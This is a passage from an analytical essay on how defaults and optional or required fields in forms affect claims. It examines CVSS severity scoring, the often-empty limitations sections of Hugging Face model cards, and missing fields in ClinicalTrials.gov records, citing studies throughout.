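A designer can also choose a default that makes the situation look bad until someone supplies evidence. A well-known example comes from computer security, where organisations rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS, 2023). FIRST, an American non-profit that supports teams responding to security incidents, publishes this public standard.

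Eleven *base metrics* describe the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. They are required, and a record without one of them is invalid. Everything else is optional and has the default "Not Defined", which software must also assume when a metric is missing from the record. The same two words have three different effects:

| Optional metrics | How the score treats "Not Defined" |
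|---|---|
| Exploit Maturity (whether attackers are using the flaw) | As "Attacked", the worst case |
| Importance of the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability | As "High", the worst case |
| Local adjustments to the base metrics, such as for a firewall | As the original base value |
| Supplemental metrics, such as whether attackers can automate the attack | As not evaluated, with no effect on the score |

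Exploit Maturity is the clearest example because this single field often changes the rating. "Attacked" means someone has reported an attack or tools exist to make one easy. "Proof-of-Concept" means example attack code is public, but no attacks or such tools are known. "Unreported" means no public attack code, attacks or such tools are known.

Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0310 PAN-OS* is a security advisory about a flaw in the company's own firewalls. An attacker could take complete control of some firewall models by sending malformed data over the network, without logging in. With the Exploit Maturity field empty, the flaw scores 9.2, or "Critical" under the scoring standard. The company set the field to "Unreported", which lowered the score to 7.2, or "High".

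To calculate these scores, FIRST's method sorts the metrics into groups and assigns each group a level, with zero the most severe. Exploit Maturity has its own group, with three levels. An empty field puts the flaw at level zero and "Unreported" puts it at level two, while the other groups don't change. A lookup table gives the score for each combination of levels. To build the table, FIRST divided about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets and asked experts to compare their severity. A small further adjustment ranks the flaws within each set. The two-point difference between 9.2 and 7.2 therefore comes from expert opinion about how much the absence of known attacks should count, not from a measurement of risk.

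Two other advisories from Palo Alto Networks show how the default affects the rating. *CVE-2026-0273 PAN-OS* describes a flaw that only a logged-in administrator can exploit, and *CVE-2026-0300 PAN-OS* describes one that attackers had already used against some customers.

| Flaw | Score with the field empty | Company's entry | Score with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0310, hardware firewalls | 9.2 (Critical) | Unreported | 7.2 (High) |
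| CVE-2026-0310, virtual firewalls | 8.7 (High) | Unreported | 6.6 (Medium) |
| CVE-2026-0273 | 8.6 (High) | Unreported | 6.1 (Medium) |
| CVE-2026-0300, with access restricted | 8.7 (High) | Attacked | 8.7 (High) |

In the last row, the company's knowledge of real attacks leaves the number unchanged. A reader who sees only "8.7" can't tell whether attackers are exploiting the flaw or nobody has filled in the field. To fix this, FIRST says a score from base metrics alone should be labelled CVSS-B, and one that also uses Exploit Maturity should be labelled CVSS-BT. The company prints both scores, so its readers can see what the field contributed. The label helps only if everyone who copies the score includes it.

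This default gives anyone with better news a reason to report it, as the careful reader does in the unravelling argument. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) applies the same principle to the required metrics. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds all details, NVD analysts rate it 10.0, the highest score, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. They will consider amending the rating if someone sends more information.

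The incentive to fill in the field creates a new way to inflate claims. Analysts can enter "Unreported" if they and their sources know of no attack or attack code, and those who search badly are the least likely to know of any. FIRST reserves "Not Defined" for cases without reliable intelligence and recommends consulting several sources, but the record has no field for how hard anyone looked. An analyst who spent five minutes on one website and a team that searched for a week can make the same entry and get the same two-point reduction. The chatbot company's "passed" also didn't show how hard anyone had looked.

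Not every default in the standard is cautious. An organisation can record that a flaw might injure people by entering "Safety" as a local adjustment, which moves the flaw into a more severe group than any base metric can. If nobody makes the entry, the software uses the base value and the score can't reach that level. A supplemental safety metric also exists, but it never affects the score, and FIRST warns that leaving it blank does not mean the flaw poses no danger to people. A hospital that relies on the published score for a flaw in a drug pump would therefore be using the worst-case assumption about attackers but making no allowance for injured patients.

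### What the cautious default costs

A severity score is a claim about danger, so a score that is too high lowers the assurance that people can take from the evidence. This happens often with Exploit Maturity, because the default scores every flaw as if it had a known exploit. The CVSS SIG, FIRST's working group on the standard, reports in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that only three to five percent of catalogued flaws have known exploits.

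An organisation might have 100 flaws with the same base metrics as CVE-2026-0310. If the field is left empty, all 100 score 9.2 and rank as Critical, so the scores don't show which ones to fix today. If someone fills it in, about four keep that score and the rest drop, many of them to 7.2.

The default can still be reasonable if missing a real attack is bad enough. Suppose an organisation must treat either every flaw as urgent or none. If 4% of flaws have exploits, treating all of them as urgent wastes effort on 24 flaws for each one that needs it. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than 24 times as bad as a needless urgent repair. For the guide's range of three to five percent, the threshold falls from about 32 times to 19. Some organisations would accept that trade-off, especially for a firewall. But the calculation applies only when nobody has checked for exploits, and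 checking takes little effort because software can automatically consult the free public lists of exploited flaws that the guide mentions.

Local conditions can matter even more. The guide starts with a flaw that scores 9.3 and adds protections one at a time, including a firewall, a system that blocks known attacks and restrictions on who can use the software. The full set lowers the score to 1.0, or to 0.1 if there are also no reported exploits. These are chosen examples, and few systems would have every protection, but they show how far a published score can be from the right one for a particular organisation.

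CVSS is designed for vendors to supply the base metrics and their customers to add the rest. The US database publishes only base metrics, although it offers a calculator for adding others. According to CVSS SIG, organisations that don't add the other metrics may set the wrong priorities and misallocate their resources. *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity*, a blog post by the security company Finite State, predicted when version 4.0 was still in preview that people would continue to use the base score most and call it simply "CVSS".

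The post also describes two optional metrics in the previous version, which recorded whether a fix was available and how reliable the report of the flaw was. The new version dropped both because people almost always gave them the same values. A field filled in this way adds nothing to the score, whatever its default, and readers cannot tell whether the usual answer was true or just convenient.

A cautious default therefore works best when the person who can correct it benefits from doing so and someone checks the correction. The chatbot company could have its software treat an empty "strength of attack" field as "no attack attempted" and require a test log from anyone who enters something stronger. It could also print "not stated" beside the result when the field was left empty, so that readers could tell low ratings caused by weak tests from those caused by unfinished forms. Some formats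 for AI evaluations instead leave unknown settings visibly blank.

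## Optional limitations sections in model cards

Anyone who publishes an AI model on Hugging Face can attach a model card with an optional section headed "Bias, Risks and Limitations", but most developers skip that section. Estimates of the share who fill it in range from 2% to 17%, depending on which models researchers counted and whether they accepted filler text. These figures measure how often developers complete the section. Whether the missing caveats make a model look better than it is depends on what else its card contains.

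### From proposal to template

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2018. At the time, developers mostly compared models by a single score on a whole test set. Under the proposal, they would also report results separately for different groups of people and conditions, and describe their ethical concerns. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey et al., 2023) lists the model card's nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

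The machine-readable part of a Hugging Face model card is a block of metadata at the top, with fields such as the model's language and licence. The rest is free text. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, this text should cover intended uses, potential limitations, training, and evaluation results.

Hugging Face's model card template suggests headings and marks some items "[optional]", such as the glossary and the funder's name, but not "Bias, Risks and Limitations". The difference has no effect in practice because, as Bhat and colleagues note, Hugging Face does not check a card's content or structure when a developer publishes a model.

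A missing caveat looks different to readers depending on how the developer left it out. If the model has no card, readers see a blank page. If the developer used the template but didn't fill in the limitations section, they see the heading with "[More Information Needed]" beneath it. If the developer deleted the heading or wrote the card from scratch, nothing shows readers that the caveat is missing.

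The template's reminder to developers that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations" of the model is easy to mistake for a real caveat, but it is the same for every model and names no risk. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open source software) that some tools, including Hugging Face's AutoTrain, create cards that contain only such placeholders. When a developer enters no metadata tags, the record still contains a default region tag, such as "region:us", according to Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues in *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research*. A program that checked only whether the tags field was empty would count that model as documented.

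### What developers filled in by 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, collected the records of all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had cards, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The article also gives the share with cards as 44.2%, which does not match its counts.

Developers choose their own section titles, so the researchers' software searched both titles and text for keywords. Any mention of CO2, for instance, counted towards environmental impact. The software categorized 89.5% of sections this way. A keyword match shows that a card mentions a topic, but doesn't show that the developer wrote anything useful about it.

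| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Controlling for model type, the share of cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week while the share with a limitations section fell by almost 0.3 percentage points, widening the gap between them.

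The environmental impact section was filled in least often. Of the 639 filled sections, 542 matched standard text generated by two model-building tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain. A person may have written the section on the other 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total. The automatic text was still useful because the tools had estimated carbon emissions and could report a figure, but no tool in the study could do the same for the ways a model might fail.

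Only 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, but these sections were long, averaging 151 words among the 1,000 most downloaded models. About 30% of all limitations sections discussed weaknesses in the data, so roughly one card in twenty described such a weakness. Another 27% discussed weaknesses in the model, such as text being cut off beyond a certain length. Disclaimers such as "not intended for production" can shift responsibility to the user without describing when the model goes wrong. They appeared in 12% of limitations sections overall but in 89% of those for the 100 most downloaded models.

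### An experiment with better cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model's card affects how many people download it. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 models that ranked in the top 5,000 by downloads, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had no card or one of 100 words or fewer. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

The researchers measured how much weekly downloads changed from the three weeks before they edited the cards to the three weeks after, then subtracted the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic, would cancel out.

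The results differed between the two batches. Downloads of the 16 models that received cards in the week of 14 November 2022 rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models that received cards a week earlier rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in their comparison group.

The article suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. That explanation seems weak, because the holiday fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, and would have affected the comparison models too. Chance variation in small groups is at least as plausible. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of caveats, because the new cards filled in everything at once. And download counts don't measure whether people understood a model's limits.

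### Dataset cards

Developers who publish datasets on Hugging Face can write similar cards for them. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site on 16 March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, which left 7,433 cards with any text. Counting every file as documentation would have almost doubled the number of datasets that appeared to be documented.

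Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in all five sections that the site's community recommends, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up only 2.1% of the text, so a developer can complete every section and still write very little about what might go wrong.

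People who maintain a popular dataset have more reason to document it, and probably more users asking them questions, so the link between popularity and good cards doesn't show that good cards attract users.

### Counts from 2024 and 2025

Those figures are now out of date. By 2025 the site had 1.86 million models, and Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of them. Many of these models are adaptations of earlier ones, and a typical adaptation's card was about half as long as the card of the model it was adapted from. About 30% of the adapted models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues think the phrases come from the software packages developers use to adapt models.

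Chakraborti and colleagues looked for text on risks in the cards of 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024, ignoring placeholder sentences from a list they had compiled. Only 2.2% of the models had any other text on risks or limitations, while 15.9% had an evaluation. About 0.1% had risk or limitation text, an evaluation and a carbon figure.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators read each card for 39 items and marked the information on each item as full, partial or absent, with the majority deciding. They found that 96% of the cards had no information about bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had none about uses the model was unsuited to.

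*RiskRAG* (Pooja S. B., 2025) reports a higher figure, with 14% of model cards mentioning risks. However, 96% of those contain risk text copied from a small set of other cards, so only about 0.6% of all cards have original risk text.

| Study | What it counted | Date of data | Share with text on risks or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Cards, by keyword | October 2022 | 17.4% |
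| Chakraborti and colleagues | Usable models with or without a card, placeholders removed | June 2024 | 2.2% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | Popular sentiment models, read by hand | August 2024 | 4% |
| Pooja S. B. | Cards that mention risks, copied text included | Published 2025 | 14% |

The results are closer than they look. Chakraborti and colleagues counted models without cards, while the two highest figures, which come from keyword and text matching, exclude them. If only half of their models had cards, the share among cards would be 4.4%, close to what Kadasi's annotators found. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap with the 2022 study to placeholders. The two samples are also 20 months apart, so some of the decline may be real.

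### Why caveats go missing

Participants in Hugging Face's *User Studies* (2022) ranked the limitations section second among the sections they look at when reading a model card, and also named it the longest and most challenging to complete. The study had only eight respondents, two of them machine learning engineers, so it can suggest a reason developers leave the section out but can't show how common that reason is.

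The work also calls for skills that one person may not have. Hugging Face's annotated template assigns technical limitations to the developer, bias and risks to a specialist in social effects, and intended uses to the project organiser. Yet individuals contributed about 88% of the usable models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, and most of them would have to fill all three roles themselves.

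Training details are easier to report than limitations because the developer chose the settings and the software usually records them. Developers have to look for failures before they can write about limitations. A developer who never tested the model on different accents has nothing to copy into the card, and may not realise there is anything to report. This would explain a finding by Chakraborti and colleagues. In a subset of 7,092 models with fuller records, the odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high for models with a reported evaluation, after adjusting for the size of the model, the developer's team and other differences.

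Among 789 models on a public leaderboard that ranks language models by test scores, however, an increase of one standard deviation in the average score was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. Companies were also less likely to document them. Chakraborti and colleagues think that competition for rank draws attention away from safety. Only about 69 of these models had any risk text, so the estimate is based on few cases, but it does not support the hope that the most capable developers will be the most candid. The researchers also did not find significantly more risk text for models trained on medical or financial data.

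Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners and concluded that documentation won't take hold at a company until it decides why and how to document its models and what to include. Developers also lose little by leaving the limitations section empty if, as the laboratory games suggest, many readers don't treat missing information as a bad sign.

### Reminding developers

If people forget about limitations or put them off until the end, a reminder during the work might help. Bhat and colleagues built DocML to test this. It adds a panel to the notebook program in which data scientists write their code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one when the user hovers over it, and links to good examples. When the user exports the card, the tool lists any empty sections but doesn't block the export.

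In a trial with 16 data scientists, researchers randomly gave half of them the DocML tool. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks: choosing and documenting a model, then building a new one and updating the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added text on ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs. None of the eight without it did, although the researchers had told everyone about model cards beforehand.

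That result is promising, but the trial was very small. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway, the chance that all three ended up in the DocML group is 56 in 560, or 10%. One of the three had a technical problem and could use the tool only at the end of the second task. Without that person, the equivalent chance is 20%.

The trial also provides a rare check on accuracy, because the researchers planted three inconsistencies between the card and the notebook. Each group of eight people had 24 chances to fix one. The group without the tool fixed ten, and the group with it fixed nine. The prompts may have changed which subjects people wrote about, but there is no sign that they made the cards more accurate.

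### Letting software write the caveats

Hugging Face tried to save developers writing by building a card-creation tool that inserts suggested text into the limitations section. The suggestions are based on the type of model and on popular existing cards, with a general default if the user doesn't specify a type. Hugging Face says the tool led to more cards, but it gives no figures and doesn't report checking whether the suggestions were true of the models.

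RiskRAG goes further and drafts a whole risk report, organised by how someone might use the model, from 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents. In a preliminary study, 50 developers preferred its reports to standard cards. A later study with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals found that the reports encouraged more careful choices between models. These benefits to readers matter, but the studies do not establish that each listed risk applies to the model. A developer who publishes the draft unread would be leaving a default in place, much like the doctors who inserted "all other systems negative", though here the error would more often make a model look worse than it is.

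Software can instead test the model and report the results. In *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, giskard-bot offered a developer a section generated from an automated scan. It warned about false positives, and the text would be added to the card only if the developer accepted it. Text based on a scan can more reasonably be called evidence than borrowed text can, although a scan can find only the kinds of failure it tests for.

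### When a blank misleads

A missing caveat inflates a claim only when the model card makes a claim that the caveat would qualify. The June 2024 figures give a rough idea of how often this happens. Of the usable models, 15.9% had an evaluation and 2.2% had text on risks. Even if every model with risk text also had an evaluation, 13.7% would have an evaluation but no risk text, so at least 86% of the models with a reported evaluation had nothing on risks.

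However, about 97.8% of models had no risk text and at most 15.9% had an evaluation, so at least five in six of the models without risk text had no reported evaluation that the blank could make look stronger. Those models give a careful reader very little assurance, though a developer can still make a strong claim elsewhere, such as in the description of what the model does.

Kadasi and colleagues provide some evidence of what readers can miss when a model card omits a caveat. About 60% of the 500 cards they studied gave no performance score. The researchers tested the models that did have one on standard collections of tweets, product reviews and financial news, and about 88% did worse than their cards had reported. But almost none of the cards named the data behind the score, so the researchers had to use substitutes. A model could score well on film reviews and badly on tweets without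 its developer having misreported anything. Kadasi and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the developers overstated performance.

Readers of such a card get no warning that the score may not carry over to other text. On a new set of 1,000 Reddit comments, the average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 on the cards. The people who labelled the comments often disagreed about the right answer, which may explain part of the drop. But a single sentence naming the test data would have helped users expect some of it.

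A blank limitations section is weak evidence that a model performs poorly. Kadasi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, at most 0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A reader who rejected every model with a sparse card would reject many good ones.

Limitations missing from a model card are sometimes described in a paper, where a reader with the time and training might find them. Bhat and colleagues rated 132 model documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, and 45 of them linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points. The researchers followed some of these links and often failed to find the information that a model card should contain. Most models have no paper to consult. Suryani and colleagues, whose data run to March 2025, found that very few models had one linked in their metadata. Leaving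 limitations to the paper is easier to defend for the most popular models, since two thirds of the 100 most downloaded had a citation section in 2022.

When an adapted model's card omits limitations, readers can check the original model's card. If a developer has only compressed a model to run on a smaller computer, most of the original's limitations will still apply, and a link to its card may be enough. Further training can introduce new faults, so a developer who has changed the model's behaviour has more to explain. Some blank limitations sections mislead nobody, at least for now, since nearly half of the models in Suryani's data had no recorded downloads.

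A filled limitations section can be as misleading as an empty one. In one company card that Bhat and colleagues quote, the makers say they tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of the model. Other data can carry the same biases, and the card describes no test for them. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people and bags in images, is far more useful. It states that the model may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in the dark. A program that checked only whether a card had a limitations section would give both cards the same mark.

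These cases support a conditional field. A site could require limitations only when a developer enters a test score, and accept answers such as "same as the original model", "see section 5 of the paper" or "we did not look for any". This would exempt most hobby projects and still require an answer where a blank does the most harm. Some developers would still enter filler, but model cards offer little evidence of how many, because Hugging Face does not enforce the section.

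## Required fields in clinical trial registries

Clinical trial registries offer better evidence of what happens when a form requires an answer. Lawmakers and journal editors have changed the requirements for ClinicalTrials.gov several times, so researchers can compare records from before and after a change. Sponsors now fill in most of the required fields in nearly every new record. It is much less clear that this has changed what they claim about their treatments.

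### A vague answer in a required field

*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) studied how drug companies used two fields, one required and one optional. All three researchers worked at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry.

The name of the treatment was a required field. Staff rejected records that left it blank, but the law behind the requirement did not specify how informative the name had to be, which limited what staff could demand. Some companies entered phrases such as "investigational drug". In May 2005, about 10% of companies' drug trial records had an entry like this, all from four companies.

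| Company | Vague drug names, 20 May 2005 | Vague drug names, 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 records (91%) | 1 of 184 (under 1%) |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 53 of 104 (51%) | 48 of 232 (21%) |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 (29%) | 32 of 299 (11%) |
| Lilly | 3 of 96 (3%) | 3 of 232 (1%) |
| All other companies | 0 of 1,619 | 0 of 3,468 |

Between those dates, on 13 September, a group of leading medical journals stopped considering papers about unregistered trials. The registry grew by 73% in under five months, and registrations spiked in the weeks around the deadline. Merck replaced 94 of its vague entries with a drug name and another 25 with a company serial number. Zarin and colleagues counted the serial numbers as specific, although they would mean little to a patient. GlaxoSmithKline corrected only 6 of its 53 vague entries and Pfizer only 4 of its 22. Their percentages of vague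 entries fell mainly because they registered many new trials with proper names.

The journals' policy probably explains the change. The field was required throughout, so the requirement itself can't, and a company that left its drug's name out of the registry now risked being unable to publish the trial. But companies were also under pressure from the public and from Congress after reports of undisclosed safety problems with drugs such as Vioxx, and the study had no comparison group that was exempt from the policy. Some researchers also didn't comply. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a later review, pooled eight studies of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005 and put the registered share at 65%.

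The count of vague names is probably too low, because the researchers searched only for obvious phrases. An entry such as "antibiotic" would have been counted as specific. An AI developer could likewise fill a required "elicitation method" field with "standard methods".

### An optional field beside it

The optional field was the *primary outcome*, the main measure used to judge a trial's treatment, such as deaths within 180 days. Naming it in advance lets readers notice if researchers later switch to whichever measure came out best. The registry added the field in October 2004 but did not require companies to fill it in during the period studied.

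Companies completed the field for 2,033 of the 2,670 trials they registered between May and October 2005, or 76%. Few companies were close to that average. Among the 20 with the largest US sales, Wyeth completed the field in all 53 of its records and Hoffmann-La Roche in none of its 13. Novartis completed it in 8 of 239, and its 231 blanks were more than a third of the industry's total.

How openly a company reported drug names was a poor guide to how openly it reported primary outcomes. Pfizer had used vague drug names in 29% of its records in May but gave a primary outcome in 99% of its new records. Merck had corrected almost all its drug names by October but gave a primary outcome in only 20% of its new records.

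One of the researchers also graded 657 of the entries, all from the ten largest companies. Under the registry's definition, an entry should include a specific measure and when researchers will take it, and 31% had both. Another 17% were vague, such as "tolerability", and the rest lacked either a proper measure or a time. When blank entries are also counted, only about a fifth of those companies' new records had both.

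The two fields differ in more than whether they are required. A sponsor always knows what drug it is testing, but describing an outcome well takes thought. Some companies also argued that both fields could reveal commercial secrets. Still, the results show why completeness is a poor way to compare a required field with an optional one. Merck's drug name field, for example, was 100% complete in May but almost useless to readers.

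### Errors, warnings and notes

Registry software has since become stricter. Miron, Gonçalves and Musen (2020), in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined all 302,091 public records on the site in April 2019 and tried a test version of its data-entry system. The system checks entries as the reporter types and displays four kinds of message.

| Message | What it means |
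|---|---|
| Error | The reporter must fix the problem, such as missing required content or two entries that contradict each other. |
| Warning | The law requires this item, or may require it. |
| Alert | There is a problem that needs attention. |
| Note | There may be a problem. The reporter should correct it if possible and may otherwise ignore it. |

Only an error stops the reporter from sending the record to the registry's staff for review. A field that produces a warning when it is empty is therefore required, but the software does not enforce it. In the test version, leaving out the number of *arms*, the groups of patients whose treatments the trial compares, produced a warning. Leaving out the *masking* field, which records who will not know which patients get which treatment, produced only a note. The law requires both fields, and Miron and colleagues could not explain why the software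 treated them differently.

The milder messages may still have led people to fill in the required fields. Among 46,289 treatment trials that started after new rules took effect in January 2017, one lacked an entry for masking and 296 lacked the number of arms. Alternatively, staff who reviewed the records may have sent incomplete ones back, or the system may show stronger messages for some trials than it did in the test. Miron and colleagues write elsewhere that the software prevents submission when required fields are empty, which is inconsistent with the warnings they saw. A form with warnings but no reviewer might have many more missing entries.

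The software reliably enforced the type of an answer, and every date, whole number, age and yes/no value in the 302,091 records had the correct form. It was less successful where it only suggested a format. The box for eligibility criteria, which say who may join the trial, opens with the recommended layout filled in, but reporters can type over it. Only 61% of records followed the layout, although the box was empty in fewer than 1%. People evidently abandon a default when it doesn't suit what they want to write. Some had to, because the layout has no place for trials with different criteria for different groups of patients.

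### Before and after the 2017 rule

The January 2017 rule specified what a 2007 law required sponsors to register. Miron and colleagues counted missing fields in trials that started before and after the rule took effect.

| Field | Missing before (of 192,985 trials) | Missing after (of 46,289 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arms | 23,832 (12.3%) | 296 (0.6%) |
| Description of the treatment | 45,433 (23.5%) | 29 (0.1%) |
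| Primary outcome | 7,786 (4.0%) | 0 |
| Time at which researchers measure it | 12,865 (6.7%) | 0 |
| Description of the outcome | 82,862 (42.9%) | 5,086 (11.0%) |
| Reason a trial stopped early | 4,385 (2.3%) | 2 (under 0.1%) |
| Method of allocating patients | 44,552 (23.1%) | 11,938 (25.8%) |
| Any hospital or other site | 20,351 (10.5%) | 5,602 (12.1%) |
| Contact details | 163,905 (84.9%) | 13,123 (28.3%) |

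Companies could once skip the primary outcome, but it was never missing from the newer records. The reason for stopping is required only if a trial ends early, and it was missing from just two of the newer records that needed it.

The 2017 rule does not explain all of this improvement, because the "before" column combines trials from many different years. Gresham, Meinert and colleagues (2022), in *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, counted missing fields by the year each trial started. The number of arms was missing for 37% of trials that began in 2005, 6% of those from 2008 and 0.3% of those from 2015 and 2016. Nearly all of the improvement came before the 2017 rule, and the steepest drop in missing data came around the time of the 2007 law. After 2017 the share rose slightly, to about 0.5%.

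The rule may have had more effect on whether trials listed their sites. Gresham and colleagues found that the share of trials with no site listed fell from 14.9% for those that started in 2016 to 5.4% for those that started in 2017. Miron and colleagues found no improvement in this field, but they used data from April 2019, when many of the newer trials were just beginning, and some sponsors may have added sites later.

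Records may also have changed without sponsors adding missing information. When the rule split the description of a trial's design into separate fields, the registry's staff moved the old text into the new fields. Miron and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm the staff did this with complete accuracy, and that the original text is no longer available even in the archived versions.

A complete record can still omit what its readers most want to know. According to DIA Global Forum's *Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a 2022 assessment by a non-profit that informs the public about research found that results listings typically didn't state whether a trial had met its goals, so readers had to work this out from the data sponsors had entered.

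### Gaps with innocent explanations

Miron and colleagues counted the allocation method as missing from a quarter of the newer trials, probably because they treated "N/A" as an empty field. The field records whether chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so "N/A" is the correct choice when all patients get the same treatment. Gresham and colleagues found that 26% of trials starting in 2017 and 2018 had a single group, almost exactly the share that Miron and colleagues counted as missing, and that only 0.3% had actually left the field empty. The match is looser for older trials, about 30% of which had a single group, so reporters may have handled the field less consistently then.

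Missing contact details may have a similar explanation. Patients need a telephone number while a trial is recruiting but have little use for one afterwards. Sponsors or the registry may remove contacts once recruitment ends, which would explain why 85% of older trials lack them, compared with 28% of newer ones. Miron and colleagues could have tested this by separating recruiting trials from the others, but they did not. A missing number would be a real failure in a trial that is still recruiting, and the published total doesn't show how many recruiting trials lack one.

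Some outcomes hardly need a description. "Death from any cause at 30 days" is clear from its title, so leaving the description blank hides nothing. For other fields, an outsider can't tell whether an answer was required. Sponsors must list secondary outcomes only if the trial has any, for example, so a blank field could mean that there were none or that the sponsor failed to list them. Miron and colleagues left this field out of their count for that reason. They could have included it if the form had made sponsors either list secondary outcomes or enter "none".

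These counts cannot be used to find wrong answers, because none of them involves checking an entry against what happened in the trial. Similarly, a required data-sharing statement can be complete and still differ from what the researchers do.

### Did registration make results less favourable?

Declaring the primary outcome in advance should make some claims more modest. If a drug does nothing, the usual statistical test has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit on each outcome. Researchers who measure ten unrelated outcomes and report the best one have a 22% chance of finding a false benefit (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If they have to name one outcome beforehand, the chance stays at 2.5%.

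Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such an effect in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
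|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

A drop from 57% to 8% is very unlikely to be chance. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

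The dates in the paper's list of trials make it hard to credit ClinicalTrials.gov with the fall in success rates. The registry opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started by then. Eleven had published their results by 2003, before the registry had a field for the primary outcome. Only one of those eleven found a benefit, as did one of the other fourteen, so success rates had fallen before the field existed. Researchers may have committed to an outcome elsewhere, such as in a plan agreed with the institute, but a required field on the registry can't have made them do it.

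Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift towards comparing new drugs with effective treatments is unlikely to explain the results. Drug companies helped to pay for or supply 92% of the later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. The researchers also doubted that the later drugs were worse, since regulators had already approved them. They took more seriously the possibilities that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and that the institute's direct involvement in nearly 80% of the later trials had affected the results.

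What the trials measured also changed. In 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones, researchers judged the treatment by an intermediate sign such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is often easier to improve than survival. This change doesn't account for the drop, because among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

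Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't establish a cause. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* found that favourable results became more common among trials of new heart and diabetes drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2005 and 2014. The agency's reviewers judged 76% of the trials from before the 2007 law to be positive and 91% of those from after it. All these drugs were approved, so the study can't show how often drugs fail in general, but it does show that a stricter registration law need not be followed by fewer favourable results.

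The study found that before the law, researchers published 95% of positive trials but only 68% of the others. As a result, 82% of published trials were positive, compared with 76% of all trials. After the law, researchers published nearly all trials of both kinds, and 91% of both published trials and all trials were positive. Only seven of the later trials were not positive, so the later publication rate for such trials is uncertain. Still, this comparison comes closer to measuring inflation than a count of filled fields does, because it checks the published record against FDA reviewers' verdicts.

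### Counting every death

The 2017 rule also added a table for deaths from any cause. Until then, a sponsor who wanted to report deaths had to enter them as adverse events (anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial) or as an outcome. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* therefore had to search the whole results section of older records for deaths. An older record that listed none could mean that every patient survived or that the sponsor had no obvious place to report deaths.

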